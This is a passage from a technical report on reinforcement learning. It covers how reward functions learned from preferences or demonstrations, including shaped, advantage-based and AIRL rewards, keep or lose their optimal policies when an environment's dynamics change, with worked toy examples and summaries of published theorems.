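The bracket is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 under P and 0 under P̂, so d equals r(1) − r(0) divided by 1 + 0.1γ under P and by 1 under P̂. If d is negative, the agent always takes a, and the divisor is 1 − 0.1γ under P and 1 + 0.2γ under P̂. All four divisors are positive, so d always has the same sign as r(1) − r(0), and it is zero when the rewards are equal. Every state reward therefore has the same optimal actions under P and P̂. Action b is best if state 1 has the higher reward, a is best if state 0 does, and the two tie if the rewards are equal.

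The edit to the dynamics is large, with ε = 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action-gap bound would have guaranteed unchanged optimal actions only for ε below 0.02.

The two-state example is unusually easy. Adding a constant to a state reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes the optimal actions, so with two states all that matters is which has the higher reward. With more states, there are many more ways to rank the states that actions can lead to, so the example doesn't show how much a change in the dynamics can alter the optimal actions in that case.

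### Rewards that depend on actions or next states

In the example, the same action is best under both sets of dynamics, but by different margins. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 in state 1 only, action b leads in state 0 by 0.33 under P and by 0.09 under P̂. A bonus of 0.2 for taking a in state 0 therefore leaves b best under P but makes a best under P̂. Because this bonus depends on the action, P and P̂ are not equivalent for rewards of the form r(s,a).

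The same device works in general. By varying the bonus for an action until it ties with the best one, an observer who sees only optimal actions can measure the gap between them. Batra proves that two sets of dynamics have the same optimal actions for every r(s,a) exactly when every advantage is the same under both, for every deterministic policy and reward. He also describes all such pairs. They are related by an invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1:

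P̂(s,a) = (P(s,a) + (1/γ) · e_s(L − I)) · L⁻¹,

where e_s is the row with a 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. The matrix converts values, so that the value function of any policy under P̂ is L times its value function under P. Any such L gives equivalent dynamics, provided that no probability comes out negative.

One matrix in Batra's paper has the rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), with a discount factor of 0.8. Applying this matrix to the dynamics in the middle column below gives the dynamics in the right column.

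| Current state and action | Chance of state 1, before | Chance of state 1, after |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| State 0, action b | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| State 1, action a | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| State 1, action b | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With a reward of 1 in state 1 only, action b has the higher value by 0.333 in state 0 and by 0.133 in state 1, both before and after the dynamics change. The difference in value between the states falls from 0.926 to 0.833, but the effects of the actions increase enough to offset this.

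Edits like this are a small part of the possible changes to the dynamics. If all transition probabilities are positive, an environment with ten states and four actions per state has 360 free parameters. The edits that leave the optimal actions unchanged for every r(s,a) form a family with 90 free parameters, and the ratio of the two counts is one over the number of actions.

If rewards can take the form r(s,a,s'), almost any change in the dynamics alters the optimal actions for some reward. In the last example, let action b in state 0 earn 3 if it leads to state 1 and −7 if it leads back to state 0, with no other rewards. Before the edit, the expected reward of b is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so all actions tie. After the edit, it is 0.5, and b is strictly best in state 0. Batra proves that two dynamics give the same optimal actions under all such rewards only if their transition rows match in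 every state with at least two actions. A row can differ without affecting the optimal actions under any such reward only if its state has a single action and rewarding visits to that state would leave all actions tied everywhere.

### From whole classes to a single reward

State rewards therefore tolerate strictly more edits than the other two forms. Every state reward is also an r(s,a) that ignores the action, so an edit that is harmless for all r(s,a) is harmless for all r(s). The first example shows that the converse fails. But this compares whole classes of rewards. An edit counts as harmful to a class if it changes an optimal action for even one reward in it, and the class of state rewards has fewer members.

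An individual state-action reward can, however, be more robust than any non-constant state reward. A state-action reward that gives 1 for one action and 0 for all others makes that action optimal under all dynamics. No non-constant state reward can guarantee this when there is a choice of actions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that, for any non-constant state reward, each deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under an equal share of all possible dynamics. With ten states and four actions, that share is about one in a million.

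Their proof takes two policies and, wherever they choose different actions, swaps the transition rows of those actions. The second policy then moves through the environment exactly as the first did before, and it earns the same return because a state reward doesn't depend on the actions. Every non-constant state reward is therefore equally sensitive when measured over all dynamics, and one can be more robust than another only with respect to particular edits. The measure also gives equal weight to all transition probabilities, and most of the environments it counts don't resemble a building with walls.

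Harwood and colleagues also show that ties for the best policy occur only in a vanishingly small share of dynamics. For nearly all dynamics, then, the action gap is positive and the best policy remains optimal under sufficiently small changes to the dynamics. Hand-built environments can easily be exceptions. In the parcel robot's loop, for example, the two routes from the farthest cell to the office are equally long, so the action gap at that cell is zero.

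When an edit to the dynamics does have an effect, state rewards can be less robust than state-action rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the set of all rewards between −1 and 1 that make an observed policy optimal over a fixed number of steps. If the rewards may depend on actions, a small edit moves this set only slightly. In a two-step task, a change of 0.01 in the transition rows moves it by at most 0.04, so every reward in the set before the edit is within 0.04 of one in the set afterwards.

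With state rewards, an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can cause a large change in the set of rewards that make the observed action optimal. In their example, the observed action is very slightly more likely than the alternative to lead to the state s₊ rather than s₋, so a reward of 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋ makes it optimal. After an arbitrarily small change, the observed action is slightly less likely than the alternative to lead to s₊, and it is optimal only under rewards that are at least as high in s₋ as in s₊. The nearest of these differs from the original by 1, half the permitted range. If the alternative leads to each state with equal probability, a state-action reward needs only a bonus of ε/2 for the observed action, which a state reward cannot express.

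Batra's theorems require exact agreement on optimal actions, so they don't cover near misses of this kind. He leaves open how similar two sets of dynamics must be when they agree only approximately. State rewards also have no formula comparable to the one with L. Comparing the cones is a finite test, but ten states and four actions give over a million policies to check.

The theorems also assume that one knows the optimal actions for every reward in the class, whereas a designer has a handful of rewards, often weighted sums of a few chosen features. It is another open question how many more changes to the dynamics would preserve the optimal actions for such a restricted set. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works with a finite collection of rewards, but it starts from numerical Q-values, which contain far more information about the dynamics than the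 optimal actions alone.

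## How a reward comes to contain facts about its training environment

So far this report has taken the reward function as given and changed only the dynamics. But designers write and adjust rewards while watching an agent in one building or simulator, and learning algorithms infer rewards from people who have one environment in mind. These people's beliefs about the environment can become part of the reward. A bonus for reaching the near hallway may be there because someone wants the robot in the hallway, or only because the office lies beyond it. In the second case, the bonus encodes a fact about the floor plan, and it becomes misleading once the door between the hallway and the office is locked.

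### Potential shaping

An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it finds any. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example of how this goes wrong. Every step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back earn 1 in total, so without discounting the agent does best by going back and forth forever. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem with an agent riding a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

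Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. The added terms cancel along any path:

Σ_t γ^t [r(s_t) + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t) − Φ(s_0).

The leftover term Φ(s_0) depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

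The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics, including edited ones, as long as the agent's reward is computed from the next state that actually occurs. In Klassen's example, a step back now loses the 3 units of reward that a step forward gained, and going back and forth gives a net reward of −2.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant, any other change can, in some environment, make a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward. More changes are harmless in a single known environment, such as moving reward between an action's possible next states without altering the action's expected reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of harmless changes for each task.

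The potential itself may contain any number of facts about the environment. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent moves on a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The number of steps remaining is estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of this estimate. If moves start to fail more often, the estimate will be wrong and may guide the agent less well, but the optimal policy under the shaped reward is still optimal under the original reward.

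### When a prediction replaces the next state

The guarantee disappears if the reward function has no next-state argument. Suppose a designer or a learning algorithm wants a reward of the form r(s,a), and so replaces Φ(s') by its expected value under the training dynamics P:

r̂(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s).

In the training environment this makes no difference to any expected return. After an edit from P to P̂, one can split r̂ into a harmless part, which is potential shaping under the new dynamics, and a remainder:

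γ Σ_s' [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] Φ(s').

The remainder is a bonus for action a, equal to the discounted drop in expected potential that the edit caused. If Φ is high in states with good prospects, the largest bonuses go to the actions whose outcomes the edit worsened most.

The parcel robot example shows how bad this can be. Suppose the potential Φ is the optimal value function for the original building, as Ng and colleagues recommend, and the caretaker then locks the fire door between the near and far hallways. A robot that pushes against the door stays where it is.

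| Behaviour after the edit | True return | Shaped, actual next state | Shaped, predicted next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the fire door forever | 0 | −7.29 | 0 |
| Go through the reading room | 6.30 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Take the loop | 4.78 | −2.51 | −2.51 |

If the formula uses the actual next state, all returns are 7.29 below the true ones, so their order doesn't change. If it uses the predicted next state, each push at the door gets 0.81 too much reward, because the formula still counts the robot as arriving in the far hallway. The robot then maximizes its return by pushing at the door forever. Fu and colleagues, and later Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, describe this failure for deterministic environments as a reason why rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning often don't transfer.

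A reward of the form r(s) can absorb such a term in fewer cases. If two actions in a state lead to different potentials, no state reward can reproduce the difference at that step. But where all the actions in a state lead to the same potential, folding works and can do the same harm. In the slip example with p = 0.10, a penalty of 0.2, and a potential of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, folding moves the goal's reward one step earlier. The agent now earns 0.8 in the harmless state, 0.6 in the bad state that a1 passes through, and nothing at the goal. The returns are still 0.480 for a1 and 0.496 for a2.

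If the exit from the harmless state jams, an agent that gets there never leaves. The original reward then gives a2 a return of −0.08, and a1 is clearly better. The folded reward gives a2 a return of 2.80, because the agent collects 0.8 at every step for being in a state that led to the goal in training. Both functions are state-based, and measuring returns in the training environment could not distinguish them. Fu and colleagues fit a separate shaping term alongside the state reward they learn, to keep such terms out of the reward.

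### Advantage mistaken for reward

Nobody needs to set out to shape a reward for this to happen. A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short segments of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The usual model assigns each segment a score G, the sum of a function g over its steps, and assumes that people choose segment 1 over segment 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)).

The learning algorithm finds the g that best fits the choices, and its users treat g as the reward. This is correct only if people judge a segment by the reward collected within it.

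In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people rarely judge behavior by its summed reward. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The researchers propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of optimal decisions and equals minus the sum of the segment's optimal advantages. They collected human preferences in a grid-world delivery task, and regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did.

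If people do judge by regret, then the g that fits their choices is the optimal advantage function A*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when A* is then used as a reward. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. The most a policy can earn in total is therefore 0, and it earns 0 by always taking an action that was optimal under the true reward. So the optimal policies don't change, which helps to explain why the usual method works so well despite its poor model of human choice.

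This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities either, but here that is a drawback. The old policy is optimal under A* however the environment has changed, so re-optimising after an edit just gives the old policy again. For example, the robot pushes at the fire door because that was the right action when the door was open. The optimal advantage A* is the folded reward from the table above, which is r(s) plus the discounted value that the agent expects next, minus the value it has now.

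Keeping the old policy sometimes works. In the slip example, the agent failed the task on the more slippery floor only because it re-optimised under the original reward, so the advantage function would have been task-robust there. But this would have been luck, because the advantage function doesn't reflect what the actions lead to under the new dynamics.

### What the experiments on advantage found

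A learned advantage function is approximate. Adding a constant to it doesn't change the predicted choices, because both segments in a pair are equally long, so the data don't determine whether the best action in a state gets exactly 0. This can matter a great deal in tasks of varying length. If the constant is too high, the agent gains by never finishing, and if it is too low, the agent may try to end the episode as fast as possible.

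Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, with preferences that a program generated from regret. They compared an agent that treats the learned function as a reward with one that picks the action with the highest learned advantage. In 90 grid worlds, the two did equally well after the researchers shifted the function so that its maximum was 0 in every state. Without the shift, performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 combinations of grid world, number of preferences, segment length and noise.

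In 73 of those 75 runs, the direction of the difference matched the prediction based on loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. The other two runs were both near-optimal. If a loop has a positive total under the learned function, the agent circles forever, which is correct behavior in some tasks but ruinous in others. Adding segments that continue after the end of an episode, with a true reward of 0 for each further step, helped. In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the maximum in each state closer to 0.

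In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 preferences than from the true reward. It learned fastest from the exact advantage.

All these tests use the same dynamics for learning the function and for scoring the agent. They show that the mistake does fairly little harm in the training environment, but they don't test whether the reward transfers. Fu and colleagues did change the dynamics. Their method for learning from demonstrations also arrives at an advantage function when r(s,a) is unrestricted. They used this version to learn a reward in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on that reward. The policy did only slightly better than acting at random. This is expected from the argument above, since after a complete redraw the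 old best actions are no better than any others.

According to Knox and colleagues, fine-tuning language models on human preferences largely avoids the problem because developers usually treat each response as a separate decision, with a discount factor of 0. Picking the response with the highest score is then correct whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if someone reused the score over a whole conversation, or after users began to react differently. The paper mentions better generalisation under changed dynamics as one motive for learning a reward that works over many steps.

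### Beliefs that were never true

An advantage function depends on the dynamics that people have in mind, which may not match those of any real environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that the advantages of any policy, optimal or not, rank all policies correctly when used as a reward, provided that the environment has the dynamics on which those advantages are based. Suppose someone watches a robot in a grid and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to a treasure. Going left from the leftmost cell then looks like a very good move. The learned function rewards this move, so a robot that optimises it pushes against the left wall, just as it would if the grid had really wrapped around when the reward was learned and stopped doing so before training.

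### Value mistaken for reward

People may also judge a segment by what they expect to follow it. Marklund and Van Roy model this judgment as the reward within the segment plus the value of its last state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what the usual method learns from choices made this way when the reward can depend only on the state.

When two segments start in the same state s and move one step, one to x and the other to y, the person compares r(s) + V(x) with r(s) + V(y), so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The usual method assumes that the person compared r̂(s) + r̂(x) with r̂(s) + r̂(y), so it fits r̂(x) − r̂(y) to the same choice. With unlimited data, the two differences must be equal. If such comparisons connect all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant everywhere, which is the paper's Theorem 2. The learned function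 therefore depends on the dynamics through V, even though its only input is the state.

An agent rewarded with V can behave quite differently from one rewarded with A*. The advantage subtracts V(s), so an agent that stays in a good state gains nothing from its earlier progress. If the reward is V, the agent receives the full value of that state at every step, even if it never collects the future rewards that make the state valuable.

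Longer segments produce a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates the two with degree β if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V*,

with β above 0 and at most 1. Here they measure a policy by its average reward per step over a long run, and V* is the optimal value relative to that average.

### A small conflation and a small edit

Their example has a common state, an intermediate state and a goal state, with rewards of 0, −1 and M respectively. In the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. (Here ε is a property of the environment, not the size of an edit.) In the intermediate state, "move" takes the agent to the goal. The action "stay" keeps the agent in the common or the intermediate state. From the goal, the agent always returns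 to the common state. The agent could be a robot that waits for a parcel, carries it at a penalty and delivers it.

The intended cycle takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1, so its average true reward per step is (M − 1)/(1/ε + 2). For any M above 1, this is higher than the average for either way of staying put, however small ε is, so changing the waiting time never changes which policy is best under the true reward.

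Let M be 20, and suppose the proxy reward, which the agent optimises, is 1 instead of −1 in the intermediate state. The intended cycle earns an average proxy reward of 21/(1/ε + 2) per step. Holding on to the parcel forever earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, although its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. The two policies earn the same average proxy reward when the average wait is 19 steps.

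| | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait in the common state | 15 steps | 25 steps |
| Proxy reward per step, intended cycle | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| Proxy reward per step, staying in the intermediate state | 1 | 1 |
| True reward per step, intended cycle | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| True reward per step of the policy that is best under the proxy | 1.12 | −1 |

Lengthening the wait from 15 to 25 steps thus turns a proxy that works perfectly into one that produces the worst possible behaviour. This edit moves less than 0.03 of probability within one row of the transition matrix. The agent earns −1 per step when it could still earn 0.70.

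The proxy looks like a minor error because its reward of 1 is a twentieth of the goal's, which corresponds to a conflation degree of about 0.11. This low degree can be enough to change the best policy because the intermediate state has a low reward but nearly the same value as the goal. At ε = 1/15, its value is 16.8 above that of the common state, against 18.9 for the goal. With M at 20, staying becomes the best policy under the conflated reward once the degree exceeds 0.126 at ε = 1/15, or 0.095 at ε = 1/25. The edit therefore lowers the limit from above the proxy's degree to below it, which makes staying the best policy.

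Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any fixed β > 0, if the degree of conflation stays above β, the optimal policy under r̂ earns −1 whenever M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For β = 0.1, these bounds are 900 and 1/30. The calculation for M = 20 shows that a much smaller M can suffice.

Theorem 3 covers the complete conflation that one-step comparisons produce. In that case the agent earns −1 for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is only 1.08 at ε = 1/15. A developer would notice this conflation in training, because the agent would never deliver anything. A slight conflation is harder to notice, since the agent may behave perfectly until the dynamics change.

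A designer who wants to encourage progress to the intermediate state could give the same bonus through potential-based shaping. The agent would gain 2 on entering the state and lose 2 on leaving it. Staying would add nothing, so the average reward for staying would remain −1, and the intended cycle would be best at every ε.

### How far the example generalises

Marklund and colleagues point to two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation: it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has states with high value but below-average reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. They have a theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general one to future work. They also expect few learned rewards to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

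Their main evidence from a more complex environment comes from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung. Completing the level ends it, so the agent can collect the reward for completion only once, but it can collect reward for being close indefinitely. This agrees with the theory, although a learned reward may also be too high at the top rung for other reasons, such as a lack of data.

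Marklund and Van Roy address this by fitting two functions at once, a reward r and a value function V for the last state of each segment. They prove that under certain assumptions this recovers a correct reward even when people's expectations are wrong. They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner, one of whom believed the grid wraps around. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the value terms then cancel.

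Whether the fitted reward is correct depends on how people really choose. Marklund and Van Roy compare the possibilities, assuming unlimited data:

| People choose by | Fitted as summed reward | Fitted as summed advantage | Fitted as reward plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Correct | Can be wrong | Correct |
| Summed advantage | Correct if their beliefs are | Correct if their beliefs are | Correct if their beliefs are |
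| Summed reward plus anticipated value | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Correct |

Fitting a separate value function does at least as well as the alternatives in every case. But if people choose by advantage, a "correct" reward is only one that ranks policies properly under the current dynamics, and changing the dynamics can still break it, whichever model the developer fits. So this remedy depends on people judging segments by their prospects rather than by the quality of the decisions in them, and the preference data of Knox and colleagues don't settle whether they do. The delivery task in that study was deterministic, so a segment's regret is the value of its first state minus the sum of its reward and the value of its last state. When both segments start in the same state, models based on prospects and on regret therefore predict the same choice.

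### Faster learning as a defence

A value-laden reward is attractive because it gives the agent early feedback on its progress. A designer might hope that it only encourages the agent to do the task as a person would. Such a reward did speed up learning in Knox and colleagues' Q-learning experiments, and *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) gives a formal account of how shaping can help by focusing exploration on a critical subset of the states.

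However, an agent can have this benefit without a value-laden reward. Potential shaping provides the same guidance without changing the optimal policy. The guidance can also be in the learner's initial Q-values instead of the reward. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner which uses the potential as its initial estimate of the Q-values makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives potential shaping. A developer can then discard the estimate after an edit and keep the reward.

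The gain in speed may also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that training converged only marginally faster with potential shaping. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which is a practical reason to use them even if the environment doesn't change.

The defence works best where the agent can remain in the most rewarding state, as the parcel robot can in the office. Suppose a learning algorithm has returned the building's value function as the reward: 10 in the office, 9 in the far hallway, 8.1 in the near hallway, 7.29 in the mail room and 7 in the reading room. The robot still takes the hallway to the office and stays there. If the caretaker locks the fire door, the robot goes through the reading room, as it would under the true reward with its penalty of 2.

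Even here the reward has become more fragile. The hallway's return is now 94.77 and the reading room's is 94.59, because the rewards for being near the office are so large that the penalty for disturbing readers barely affects the total. Under the true reward, the hallway stays the best route until its door sticks on 61% of attempts, but with the value function as its reward, the robot switches to the reading room at 7.7%.

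A different edit removes the condition the defence depends on. Suppose someone now sends the robot back to the mail room for another parcel one step after each delivery. Under the true reward, it is optimal to keep delivering along the hallway. With the value function as its reward, the robot earns 9 per step by waiting in the far hallway, one cell short of the office, but averages only 8.6 per step by making deliveries, so it stays in the hallway with the parcel.

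## Learning rewards that depend only on the state

A learned reward becomes fragile when it includes part of the value function. Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by fitting the value with a separate function. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), fits two functions of the state to a set of demonstrations. After training, g(s) should represent the reward, and h(s) should represent the reward the demonstrator expects to collect later. The developer keeps g and can discard h.

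### How AIRL works

AIRL assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the same kind of bonus that Xu uses to remove jumps. With a temperature of 1, such a demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability exp(A*(s,a)), where the advantage A* now includes the bonus. It sometimes takes worse actions, and their frequency shows how much worse they are.

Training sets two programs against each other. A policy π imitates the demonstrator, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator rather than from π:

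D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / [exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)].

The algorithm already knows π(a|s), so training the discriminator only adjusts f. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D separates the demonstrator's steps from the policy's.
3. Give every step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward.

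Suppose the demonstrator takes the hallway on 60% of its visits to the mail room and the policy does so on 30%. The best f for this action is log 0.6, so D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3, and the policy receives a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for taking the hallway. It then takes the hallway more often until the two frequencies are equal. At that point, D is ½, the reward in step 3 is zero, and f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which equals A*(s,a).

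Left at that, the method would return an advantage function, with the faults described in the previous section. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict f to the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

In a deterministic environment the advantage has the same form, r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s). The paper proves that, under a condition on the dynamics discussed below, if f matches the advantage for every possible move, then g equals the true reward and h equals V*, each up to a constant.

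*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why it helps to restrict the reward to states by counting unknowns. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward r(s,a) has 64 values. The demonstrator's action probabilities supply only 48 independent numbers, because they sum to 1 in each state. That leaves 16 values free, one per state. For any value function, exactly one r(s,a) produces both that value function and the observed behaviour. A state reward has only 16 values, so the 48 numbers can be enough to determine it.

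### Theorem 5.1 and linked states

Whether state-only rewards are enough depends on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. The dynamics satisfy the "decomposability condition" if every state is linked to every other.

The parcel robot's building satisfies the condition because the robot can wait, which links each cell to its neighbours. The slip example fails it because nothing links the goal to the other states. Only the goal can follow the harmless state or the bad state that a1 passes through. This is why moving the goal's reward one step earlier in that example didn't change any return.

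Theorem 5.1 supposes that the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r'(s) both depend only on the state, and that their optimal Q-functions differ by some function k of the state:

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − k(s) for every state and action.

Equivalently, both rewards produce the same action probabilities. If the decomposability condition holds, then by the theorem r' is disentangled, meaning that it has the same optimal policy as r under all dynamics.

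The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other, which gives

r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) k(s') − k(s).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of k at the next state must be the same for every action in s. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state, so k must be equal at all the states that can follow s. Because the links connect all the states, k is constant across the environment, and r' equals r plus a constant.

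This proof is sound for deterministic environments, but it relies heavily on the demonstrator's randomness. A robot that always takes the best route can behave identically under different rewards, as it did with reading-room penalties of 2 and 5. The random demonstrator assumed in the proof enters the reading room less often when the penalty is higher, so its behavior reveals the penalty. Cao and colleagues note that without the randomness very little can be said about the reward. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, but not necessarily with the probabilities the proof assumes.

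As with a learned advantage function, the leftover constant is harmless only in tasks that never end.

### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, only the expected values of k have to match, so Fu and colleagues' claim that all successor states must have the same potential no longer follows. The theorem itself also fails, as an example with three rooms shows. From every room, the action "safe" leads to the plain room, and "gamble" leads to the good room or the bad room with equal probability. One step can lead to any of the three, so they are all linked.

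| Room | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bad | 0 | 1 |

Under either reward, gambling earns 0.5 on average at the next step and playing safe earns 0.4. All rooms offer the same choices, so later steps don't distinguish the two rewards either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator gambles 52% of the time under both. The learned reward therefore meets every assumption of the theorem, even though it swaps the values of the good and bad rooms. If the dynamics change so that gambling reaches the good room 70% of the time, an agent that optimises the learned reward will play safe and earn a true reward of 0.4 per step, when gambling would earn 0.7.

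The right condition is a rank test. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) derive it for a different problem in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that it is equivalent to a condition of Cao and colleagues for learning a state reward from one demonstrator. The test subtracts the transition matrix of each other action from that of the first action and stacks the differences. With n states, the stack must contain n − 1 linearly independent rows, so that only a constant k has the same expected value under every action. The three rooms fail the test because every row of the stack is a multiple of (0.5, −1, 0.5), which gives one independent row instead of the required two.

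In deterministic environments, the rank test and the decomposability condition are equivalent. Environments with random transition probabilities almost always pass the rank test. With 16 states and 4 actions, for example, only 15 of the 48 rows need to be independent. The conclusion of Theorem 5.1 therefore holds in many random environments, but not for the reason given in its proof.

Rolland and colleagues also show that demonstrations commonly fail to determine the reward when the state includes a variable that the agent can't influence. Suppose the state records whether the building's lights are on, and the caretaker switches them on a schedule. The robot's actions don't affect the lighting, so the demonstrations are compatible with any bonus for a lit building. A wrong bonus does no harm under these conditions, but it could change the robot's behavior if the robot is given access to the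 light switch.

AIRL may not find the reward even when the rank test succeeds. The ideal f(s,a,s') is log π(a|s) for the demonstrator's policy, which doesn't depend on the next state. But AIRL computes f as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), which changes with the next state unless h is the same at every possible next state. Fu and colleagues describe f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage when transitions are random, and their proof that g converges to the reward covers only deterministic environments.

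### Theorem 5.2 and rewards that use the next state

Theorem 5.2 states a converse, that if a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled under all dynamics, it must depend only on the state. As written, this conflicts with the result of Ng and colleagues, because potential shaping uses the next state and still preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics.

The proof doesn't cover this case, because its example uses a learned reward of the form r(s,a), which depends on the current state and action. The environment has three states, S, A and B. Action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is higher in A than in B. The learned reward gives +1 for taking a and −1 for taking b. This works until a change in the dynamics swaps the two destinations, after which the agent always goes to B. If the learned reward instead gave +1 for arriving in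 A and −1 for arriving in B, the agent would still go to A after the swap.

The example shows that one particular state-action reward isn't disentangled. More generally, if the true reward depends only on the state, any disentangled reward of the form r'(s,a) must also depend only on the state. To prove this, consider dynamics in which all actions in a state s have the same consequences. The true reward makes these actions equally good, so r' can agree only if it gives them all the same reward. The same argument applies to every state, so r' is a state reward.

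When rewards may depend on the next state, the converse proved by Ng and colleagues implies that potential shaping is the main change to a reward that preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. Since f differs from g only by potential shaping, transferring all of f is in principle as safe as transferring g, as long as the code computes f from the next state that actually occurs.

### AIRL's transfer experiments

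Fu and colleagues first tested the method on the random environments from the previous section, where a learned r(s,a) had failed to transfer. The true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward. After the researchers redrew the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as one trained on the true reward.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test environment. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led it to the goal consistently. AIRL with a state-action reward encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. The policy from GAIL, a related method that imitates behaviour without recovering a reward, scored −29.9 when transferred directly. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories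 instead of single steps, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

GAN-GCL is a weak comparison because it learned poorly even in the original environments. Its low scores still show that restricting the reward to states doesn't help if the rest of the method fails.

The third test was the ant with two disabled legs. A healthy ant runs sideways. An agent trained in the disabled body on AIRL's state-only reward learned a different gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the score of an agent trained on the true reward. The new gait is good evidence that the reward contained more than the old behaviour, but the score is well below what a reward correct up to a constant would produce. One likely reason is that a healthy ant never crawls, so the demonstrations contain little information about the states that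 matter in the disabled body.

### Matching the states a demonstrator visits

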